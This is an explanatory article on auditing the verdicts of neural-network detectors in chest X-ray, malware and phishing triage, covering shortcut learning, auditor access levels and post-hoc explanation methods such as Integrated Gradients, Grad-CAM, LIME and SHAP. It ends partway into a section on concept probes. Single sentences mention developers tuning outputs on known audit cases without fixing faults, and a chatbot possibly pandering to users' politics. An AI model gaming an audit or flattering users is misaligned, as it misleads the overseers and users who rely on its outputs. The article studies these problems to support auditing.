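# Checking the verdicts of neural networks after the fact in detection and triage

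## What it takes to check a neural network's verdict

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Hospitals, security companies and mail providers use neural networks for detection and triage. Detection means deciding whether a case contains a particular thing, such as a tumour on a scan or malicious code in a file, and a model that does this is called a detector. Triage means sorting cases by urgency or deciding which ones a person sees. The verdict is the output that the rest of the system acts on, which may be a label, a score or a place in a queue.

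People sometimes have to find out afterwards whether a verdict was sound, for example when a patient complains, an infected laptop turns up, or a regulator writes a letter. An audit is a check, made from outside the model, on whether the model reached its verdicts correctly. Audits are difficult because a network outputs a score without a reason that people can read. Researchers have built many methods for recovering the reason later, but they disagree about how far to trust the results.

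The first of three example systems is a chest X-ray reader. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public clinic in Singapore that began running every chest film through a commercial network, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, in January 2025. Films that the network scores as abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. For the others, the clinic's own doctor may look first and send the patient home, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. At the clinic's chosen threshold for "abnormal", a score of 0.10, the network has a sensitivity of 93.2% (the share of abnormal films that it flags) and a specificity of 71.7% (the share of normal films that it clears). Over ten weeks it processed 587 films and classified 177 as normal.

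The malware detector in these examples scores each file based on its bytes. The security software around it quarantines any file that scores above a threshold and lets the rest run. In the phishing queue, a network ranks suspicious emails, and analysts work down from the top until their shift ends.

### From pixels to a score

All three compute their scores in much the same way. They first turn the input into a list of numbers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shrank each film to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and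 so on through perhaps a hundred layers. A last formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the final sum z into a score between 0 and 1.

An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. Developers run labelled films through the network and measure how far the scores are from the labels, and the algorithm shifts every weight slightly to narrow the gap. They repeat this until the scores stop improving.

In a small enough model, the weights would explain the verdict. If a detector had only two inputs, "there is a tag in the corner" and "there is a shadow on the lung", and computed 4 × tag + 0.2 × shadow, anyone could see that it relies mainly on the tag. A deep network has millions of weights and its inputs are pixels, so neither "tag" nor "shadow" is listed as an input. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary training doesn't require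 the values in the middle layers to represent anything a person could name either. An auditor who has every weight can follow each multiplication behind a verdict and still not know whether the score depended on the lung or on the corner of the film.

### Truth, reason and reproduction

Checking a verdict can involve three different questions: whether it was true, whether it rested on a sound reason, and whether someone can repeat the computation and get the same result.

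Checking whether a verdict is true means comparing it with the world. A CT scan or a biopsy provides this comparison for the film, and for the file an analyst can run the program on an isolated machine and watch what happens. Reproducing a verdict depends on keeping records. If the hospital kept the film as the network received it, along with the version of the weights then in service, the processing code and the threshold, anyone can run the film again and get the same score, apart from some rounding. This is useful because it shows that the verdict in the log came from that model. It doesn't show why the model reached that verdict, since a detector that relied on the wrong feature would rely on it again in the second run.

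*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) treats audit trails and interpretability as separate mechanisms. An audit trail records how people developed and deployed a system, while interpretability opens the system's own characteristics to scrutiny. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Its conditions include documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency (the availability of information about a system) and explainability (making the system's processes understandable to people), and they hold that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. A hospital could therefore run an auditable detector without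 knowing why it flagged anyone. The paper lists this lack of explanations among the main technical barriers to auditing.

### A thousand films and a hospital tag

A neural network's verdict can be correct even when the basis for it is unsound, as an invented example shows. A developer collects 1,000 chest films, of which 100 show disease. That rate is realistic, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for chest films. One of the contributing hospitals treats most of the very sick patients, and its staff place a small metal tag at the edge of each film.

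| | Tag | No tag | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All films | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A detector that reads only the tag flags 135 films, 90 of them correctly. Its sensitivity of 90% (90/100) is slightly lower than the Singapore reader's, but its specificity of 95% (855/900) is much higher, so on paper it compares well. Although the detector does not examine the lungs, 945 of its 1,000 verdicts are true and all 1,000 are reproducible.

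At a hospital that uses no tags, the same detector flags no films. If 100 of the next 1,000 films show disease, it misses all 100, but its overall accuracy drops only from 94.5% to 90% because it correctly clears the 900 healthy ones. Someone tracking only accuracy might attribute the drop to an unusual month.

The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the thing to be detected. Ordinary testing will not expose it. Developers usually split their films at random into a training set and a test set, so the tag appears in both at about the same rates, and the detector scores about 90% and 95% on new films. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom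 right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have sorted the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have shown which rule the network had learned. The hospital tag is a plausible shortcut, since Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of films from each of two hospital systems.

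A detector can have a sound reason for its verdict and still be wrong. One that responds to shadows on the lung will sometimes flag an old scar, as a radiologist might. But doctors know how to anticipate errors of this kind, and the errors will be much the same at the next hospital. Checking a detector's reasons is useful in practice because its past accuracy carries over to a new place only if whatever produced that accuracy is present there too.

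### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's verdict using a separate procedure that doesn't change the model. A familiar kind is the heat map, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the score. The doctors at the Singapore clinic see a heat map next to each film.

When the tag detector flags a film, a heat map that highlights the metal tag is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on. A map that highlights a hazy patch in the left lung instead is only plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. A radiologist who had to choose between the two maps with no other information would very likely choose the one of the lung.

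Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In the clinic, a plausible but unfaithful map of the lung would do similar harm, because it would remove a doubt that the clinician should have kept.

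Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would favour the answers with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

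Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work on language models, points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One proxy is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the verdict changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will prove strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees, for a given model, task or region of inputs. That seems sensible, but it makes an auditor's job harder, since a method that is faithful on most films may fail on the one in dispute.

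Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not complete the check. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability, where predictions match outcomes, from faithfulness, where the explanation matches the model. They argue that the two together still do not show that the model works as the phenomenon does. Their target is scientists who infer natural mechanisms from a trained network, but a similar limit applies to audits. A faithful heat map shows that the detector used the metal tag, but the auditor must already know that tags do not cause pneumonia. This is easy with a tag, but much harder when the detector relies on a fine texture that radiologists have no name for. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts of this sort, patterns almost invisible to the eye. In such cases, the auditor may know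 exactly what the model used but be unable to say whether it is a shortcut or a real sign of disease that people had overlooked.

### What the auditor holds

What an auditor can check depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and the values computed inside the network, while grey-box access gives a partial view of the network's inner workings. Training data and documentation are classed separately as "outside-the-box" access, and an auditor may have the weights without them.

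An auditor who can see only the network's outputs can paint over the tag, resubmit the film and compare the scores. If the score collapses, that is strong evidence that the network relied on the tag. But the auditor has to suspect the tag first, because there are far too many possible alterations to try them all. Casper and colleagues stress that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

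Access to the weights reduces the guesswork in the search. An auditor can use them to calculate, for all pixels at once, how much the score would move if each pixel changed slightly. The auditor can also train a simple classifier on the network's internal values to see whether it can recover some property of the input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be pandering to its users' politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the internal values, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many harmless sample conversations. By the same reasoning, a network that reads the films could hardly depend on the tag if its internal values carried no trace of it. Finding a trace would not show that the network depends on the tag, because a network may encode the tag without using it. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect and still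 under development.

Someone who holds the training data can check for possible shortcuts by counting, without running the model. The tag appears on 90% of the diseased films and 5% of the healthy ones, which is a strong warning that a model may rely on it, but not proof that it does. As Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not by design have used the position shortcut that their simpler network used. Finding out which of the available shortcuts a model uses therefore requires examining the trained model itself.

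For this reason Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every part as well. The same black-box test also works on different models and exposes few trade secrets. Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that outputs alone do not always suffice. They disagree mostly about how much more access an auditor should get by default. In the tag example, the training data and the ability to submit films would be enough, without the weights. Counting tags in the training data would identify the possible shortcut, and painting over the tag in the films would test whether the model relies on it. A shortcut that nobody can see or name would be harder to find and test this way.

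### Cases that nobody opens

Triage makes a neural network's verdicts harder to check because a person sees and corrects the false alarms but may never see the cases that the network ranks low.

If radiologists at the tagged hospital open only the 135 flagged films, they will find that 90 are diseased, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. They learn this from work they were doing anyway, but they cannot work out the sensitivity, because they don't know that ten of the 865 unopened films are also diseased. Similarly, phishing analysts who stop at message 200 don't learn whether message 201 was phishing. A malicious file that the detector clears will run, and people discover the mistake only if someone notices the damage and traces it back to the file.

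How serious this is depends on what happens to the low-ranked cases. The US rule for radiological triage software, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers products that reorder the work but leave every case in the reading queue. These products may not mark locations in the image, and under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification*, they provide no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. A US radiologist eventually sees every film, but the software doesn't show why one came before another. In Singapore, too, a radiologist reads every film, and the clinic can call a patient back.

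Other products work without a radiologist. The company Oxipit has European certification for software that reports chest films by itself when they show no abnormality. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained clearance to close breast screening cases without a radiologist, the first such clearance according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara puts the share of normal images in such screening at around 97%, so the number of unread cases could become very large. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the law in the United Kingdom still requires a human signatory. They warn that once radiologists stop reporting these films, hospitals can no longer use discrepancy audits, a traditional form of quality control in radiology. They suggest that radiologists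 read a random selection of the films that the network has called normal.

Such sampling detects large failures more reliably than small ones. If radiologists re-read 5% of the 865 films that the tag detector clears, they look at 43, and there is about a 60% chance that these include none of the ten missed cases. At the hospital without tags, the detector clears all 1,000 films, so a 5% sample would contain five diseased films on average and reveal the failure almost immediately. Tracking the share of flagged films, which would have fallen from 13.5% to zero, might reveal it even sooner. Vara's certification depends in part on related monitoring. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes a system that sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in the mammography hardware.

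Developers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this produces more false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite studies of autonomous reporting with sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. At 99% sensitivity, the network would miss one diseased film among the example's thousand, and a 5% sample would have a one-in-twenty chance of including it. Sampling over months of use would be more likely to reveal misses, but that may be too late for the patient whose film went unread.

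## Methods that score the parts of the input

When someone reviews a disputed case, they usually look for a reason using feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the verdict. The parts may be pixels, patches of an image, words in an email or measured properties of a file. The scores form a heat map when drawn over an image.

A few methods are used far more than the rest. Grad-CAM and its variants dominate work on radiographs, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025). *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that the most common methods in healthcare studies that evaluated explanations with users were SHAP, in 17 studies, and Grad-CAM, in seven. In security, *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that the literature concentrates on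 SHAP and LIME. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients belong with these three methods, partly because Grad-CAM is built on gradients.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM require the network's weights. LIME and the general form of SHAP only require submitting altered inputs and reading the scores. A clinic that has bought a closed product can therefore run only these two methods itself, and only if the vendor lets it submit altered films.

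The two-input detector from the previous section makes the methods easy to compare. It computes z = 4 × tag + 0.2 × shadow, where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and converts z to a score with 1/(1 + e^−z). A film with both a tag and a shadow has z = 4.2 and scores 0.985, while a film with neither has z = 0 and scores 0.5.

### The plain gradient

The gradient with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. For a network f and an input x, the score of pixel i is

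gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these rates into maps. They reasoned that very close to x, even a complicated network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradients as the weights. A single backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel. They then took the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels. Their maps therefore show how strongly the score responds to a pixel but not in which direction.

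The user chooses little beyond whether to keep the gradients' signs and whether to differentiate the final score or the sum z before it. An auditor without the weights could estimate the gradients by changing each pixel slightly, one at a time, but a film of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 extra runs of the network.

In the two-input detector, the gradients of z are the weights, 4 for the tag and 0.2 for the shadow. On a film with both features, the gradients of the final score are much smaller, 0.058 and 0.003, because the curve that turns z into a score is nearly flat close to 1. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, even if that feature isn't on the film. On a film with a shadow but no tag, the score's gradient for the tag is 0.99, because adding a tag would change the score a great deal. It would be wrong to read that gradient as evidence that a tag produced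 the verdict.

Where a function is flat, its gradient can also miss a feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the whole output.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along a route instead of at a single point. The route starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to detect, such as an all-black image. It then runs in a straight line to the actual input, so that the image gradually brightens from black into the film. The score of pixel i is the difference between its value in the film and its value in the baseline, multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

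IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced images. For the function that goes flat, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

This is an example of completeness, the property that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. In the two-input detector, when the baseline is a film with neither feature, the tag gets 0.462 and the shadow 0.023. They add up to 0.485, which is 0.985 − 0.5. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps if the sum is wrong.

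*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines linearity for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. An attribution method is linear if it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader version, in which the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of the scores for each. If a hospital averages two networks, it can then average their attributions too. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For the sum z in the two-input detector, any method with both properties must give the tag 4 and the shadow 0.2 when the baseline has neither tag nor shadow.

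Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how that total should be divided when features act together, so it does not guarantee that the scores are right. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how a neural network responds when a feature changes.

The user's main choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output close to zero and carries no signal. For pictures they use a black image, and for text they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. The two-input detector does not meet the first condition because its output for an empty film is 0.5, so the scores account only for the rise above 0.5.

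The formula gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that has the same value in the X-ray and the baseline, because the first factor is then zero. With a black baseline, a truly black pixel therefore gets no credit. This matters on chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a detector may be looking for air that has escaped around a collapsed lung. To find out whether the detector had used that dark area, an auditor would need a different baseline.

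An Integrated Gradients score is one input part's share of the difference between the network's output for the film and its output for a baseline, calculated along a straight line between the two inputs. The score has no definite meaning unless the baseline is specified.

### Grad-CAM

The convolutional layers of a neural network produce feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers showing where in the image a pattern occurs. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers detect more complex ones such as parts of objects. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) draws its heat map from the last convolutional layer, because the layers after it usually lose the information about where things are.

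The calculation has two steps. For each feature map Aₖ, the program takes the gradient of the class score y (before the final formula) with respect to every cell and averages over all Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This average says roughly whether more of pattern k would raise the score, and by how much. The program then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its average, and sets negative results to zero:

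L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to metal edges and has the value 2 in the cell with the hospital tag, while another responds to soft shadows and has the value 1 in a cell over the lung. If their average gradients are 0.5 and −0.1, and nothing else is active, the tag's cell gets 1.0 and the lung's cell gets −0.1, which the method sets to 0. The heat map shows the tag in bright colours and leaves the lung blank, although the shadow lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only the regions that support the class.

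Grad-CAM has no baseline, and its values do not add up to the score. The user chooses the class and the layer. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, so on a film of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches this grid smoothly over the film, which makes the map look more precise than it is. A tag only a few pixels wide would appear as a much larger soft blob. Software also commonly rescales each map to the full range of colours, so red on one film may stand for a much larger value than red on another.

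Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the coarse map by a finer one derived from gradients, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. A bright cell in the coarse map means that the layer detected patterns there that, averaged over the whole image, raise the score.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME imitates the detector with a simple model that only has to match it near the case in question. It does this without looking inside the detector, so it works on any detector that returns a score.

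For a chest film, a program first divides the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the film with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs every copy through the detector. Copies that resemble the original more closely get a larger weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy z and the original x. Finally the program fits a weighted sum of the patches, g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, where z′ᵢ is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises

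Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

with no more than K patches allowed a weight other than zero. For an email, words take the place of patches, and the program deletes words instead of greying out patches.

A LIME score of 0.3 for a patch means that keeping the patch instead of greying it out adds 0.3 to the fitted sum, which only approximates the detector's score. If the detector behaves in a complicated way even among the near copies, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can at least measure how well the sum fits the copies and report that along with the scores.

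The user of LIME must choose how to divide the image, what to put in place of a missing patch, how many copies to make, the width σ of the neighbourhood and the limit K. The replacement needs care on a chest film, because a uniform grey patch on a dark lung may itself look like a shadow, and removing healthy lung could then raise the score.

The method has found real shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" worked as a shortcut, like the hospital tag, because it appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because any reader can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

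### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to features. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the detector's output for this case and its average output.

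To calculate the scores, one starts with no feature known and reveals the features of the case one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when each joins. Because the change depends on which features came earlier, one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and there are d features in total, the score of feature i is

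φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, these are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output minus the average output (completeness). Absent features must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

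A detector with 135 features has 2^135 possible sets of features, about 4 × 10^40, so programs sample the sets or use arithmetic shortcuts. Kernel SHAP uses the same weighted fit as LIME, but its weights are chosen so that a calculation over every set gives the exact Shapley scores. These weights are largest for sets with very few or very many features, whereas LIME gives the most weight only to copies that are nearly intact. If the model is a weighted sum and its features are independent, each feature's score can be calculated without sampling by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average.

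SHAP scores depend on choices made before the formula is applied. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, list the choices a malware analyst faces: which features or groups of features count as players, what rule fills in missing features, which background files supply the values, and how to turn a set of known features into an input the detector can read.

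### A malware score worked by hand

Consider a malware detector whose output equals a feature B, which is 1 if a file has high entropy and 0 otherwise. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compression or encryption raises it. Suppose half of all files have high entropy. A second feature R always equals B, perhaps because it measures the same thing in another way, but the detector ignores R.

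The file in question has B = R = 1, so the detector outputs 1. When a feature is missing, the program fills it in with values drawn from all files, independently of the features it has kept. The expected outputs are:

| Features kept | What the program fills in | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | B and R | 0.5 |
| B only | R | 1 |
| R only | B | 0.5 |
| B and R | Nothing | 1 |

If B joins first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and R then adds nothing. If R joins first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because the detector doesn't read R and the program still draws B at random. B then raises it to 1. B adds 0.5 in both orders and R adds 0, so the SHAP scores are 0.5 for B and 0 for R. Their sum equals the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 0.5, and they correctly show that the detector ignores R.

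The 0.5 for B depends on the background files as well as on the detector. If the analyst had used a collection of malware in which 90% of files have high entropy, the average output would be 0.9 and B would get 0.1. With a collection of clean files in which 10% have high entropy, B would get 0.9, even though the detector and the file are the same. SHAP scores therefore explain why this file scored differently from the average background file.

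Filling in missing features independently of the known ones is the interventional rule. If x_S stands for the known values and Z for values of the missing features drawn from the whole background, the rule is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)]

The conditional rule instead averages over the background files that agree with the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

When only R = 1 is known, the interventional rule draws B from all files, while the conditional rule draws it from files with R = 1, all of which have B = 1. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule but then assume that the features are independent to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the interventional rule, so "SHAP" in a report may refer to either. Both rules have drawbacks. The interventional rule runs the detector on files that do not exist, such as one with R = 1 and B = 0. The conditional rule can credit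 features that the detector never uses, as Mohseni and colleagues prove.

### One email, several explanations

The methods measure different things, so they can disagree about the same verdict without any of them being wrong. Even two methods that are complete and linear may divide the total differently. On the two-input film, SHAP gives the tag 0.459 and the shadow 0.027, close to the 0.462 and 0.023 from Integrated Gradients. The gap is wide in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where a model outputs the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the route. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat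 subjective".

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) applied three methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to the same phishing detector, a small language model called DistilBERT. One test email warned of "unauthorized actions linked to your account" and demanded a reply within 30 minutes. The detector classified it as phishing with a confidence of 0.99. All three methods ranked "your" as the most important word, but they differed on much of the rest. LIME counted "team", "actions" and "to" as evidence against phishing, while Integrated Gradients counted all three as evidence for it.

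The results differ partly because LIME deletes a word, while Integrated Gradients fades its numerical representation towards zero. LIME also listed "your" once, while the other two methods scored its two occurrences separately. SHAP gave credit to "es", a fragment that the detector's word-splitter produced and that an analyst cannot use. Nobody knows what the detector relied on in this email, so the comparison cannot show which method was closest. Because the methods gave different results, an incident report stating that the word "team" counted in favour of phishing should name the method used.

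LIME and sampled SHAP depend on random draws, so a second run can score the same input differently. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran several methods twice with different random seeds and measured how many of the ten top-ranked features were the same. They also timed each method as it explained the test files. Their PDF malware detector uses 135 features and their phishing website detector uses 38.

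| Method | Shared top ten, PDF malware | Shared top ten, phishing sites | Seconds, PDF malware | Seconds, phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 100% | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| LIME | 12% | 56% | 194 | 18 |
| SHAP | 17% | 77% | 402 | 43 |

Two sets of ten features picked at random from 135 would share about 7% of their features on average, so LIME's 12% on PDF files is not far from chance. Shreekumar and colleagues were promoting a rival design of their own, and larger samples would have made LIME and SHAP more consistent, though even slower. Even so, an analyst who runs LIME once on a file with many features should not rely on the exact ranking. The other methods' 100% shows only that they involve no randomness, since a program that always named the first ten features in the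 file would also score 100%.

The more careful users of these methods draw modest conclusions from them. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) describes two detectors whose accuracy fell from about 99% on ordinary emails to about 64% on emails designed to fool them. It uses LIME to explain verdicts on selected emails and SHAP to identify the words that matter most overall, and treats both as supporting evidence rather than proof of how the detectors work.

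### What the scores leave out

A list with one score per feature cannot show how features work in combination. Shreekumar and colleagues mention that links and images together may indicate phishing when neither does so alone. Suppose one detector outputs 1 only if an email has both links and images, and another outputs 1 if it has either. If the baseline is an email with neither, SHAP scores links and images at 0.5 each under both detectors for an email that has both. Removing the images would change the first detector's verdict but not the second's, so an analyst could not tell from the scores how an attacker might evade the detector.

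Researchers can calculate scores for pairs of features. A pair's interaction score is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the detector that requires both features and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the one that accepts either, so it distinguishes them. The obstacle is the number of pairs, which is 9,045 for 135 features and about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224 by 224 film. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), an audit of a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer, describes each scan in terms of its lung nodules, the small growths that may be cancerous, which leaves few enough parts to make scores for combinations practical.

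The scores also don't show why a region mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their heat map locates the cat in a photograph but leaves it unclear why the network called it a "tiger cat". The location is nearly enough to explain the verdict when a map highlights a metal tag, but not when it highlights the lower left lung, where the detector may have responded to fluid, an old scar, a rib's edge or the grain of the image.

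A network can rely on the relevant part of an image and still give the wrong verdict, so a sensible-looking map offers only limited reassurance. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images*, Khadidos, Nanyonga and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on 5,863 children's X-rays and applied Grad-CAM and LIME to representative cases. They report that both methods highlighted clinically relevant lung regions and take this as support for the reliability of the predictions. But one of the networks, DenseNet121, also flagged 126 of the 234 healthy children in the test set as having pneumonia. Khadidos and colleagues also caution that the maps may vary with the parameter settings.

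Some properties belong to the whole image and not to any part of it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. The same would be true of a model that reads chest X-rays and has learned the overall contrast of one hospital's machine. A heat map for that model would still direct a doctor to its brightest spot.

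*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), which applies SHAP to a malware detector made of decision trees, notes that numerical importance scores are not an explanation people can read. Someone has to work out what the scores have in common. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SHAP scores for individual words to help diagnose a phishing detector's errors, such as passing a professional newsletter as safe. SHAP supplied the word scores, but the researchers had to read through the failures by hand to infer that the detector had learned a simple but brittle rule.

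## Methods that explain by concepts, altered cases, training examples or words

Other post-hoc methods are meant to do some of the interpretation that feature attributions leave to a person. They explain a verdict by properties that people can name, changes to the case that would reverse the verdict, the training cases that influenced it, or a description in words. The methods require different things from the developer, and they would answer different questions even if they all worked perfectly.

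| Explanation | What it needs | What it produces | Audit question it would answer if it worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | The weights, and cases with and without the property | A number for the property's effect on the score | Does the verdict depend on the hospital tag? |
| Altered case | The ability to submit cases, and often an image generator | A near copy of the case with the opposite verdict | What would have had to be different for the verdict to change? |
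| Training-case ranking | The weights and the training data | Training cases in order of their effect on the verdict | Which training cases led to this verdict? |
| Written rationale | A detector that is a language model | A few sentences | What reason did the model act on? |
| Translated activity | A language model's internal values, and a trained translator | A text describing those values | What information was the model using but not writing down? |

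### Concepts

A concept is a property that people can name, such as a ruler beside a mole or a metal tag on a film. To look for the tag inside a network, an auditor runs films with and without tags through it and records the values that one layer computes for each film, called activations. The auditor then fits a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, to tell the two groups apart and measures its accuracy on new films. If the groups are equally large, 100% accuracy means that the layer carries the information, and 50% means that no simple weighted sum can find it there.

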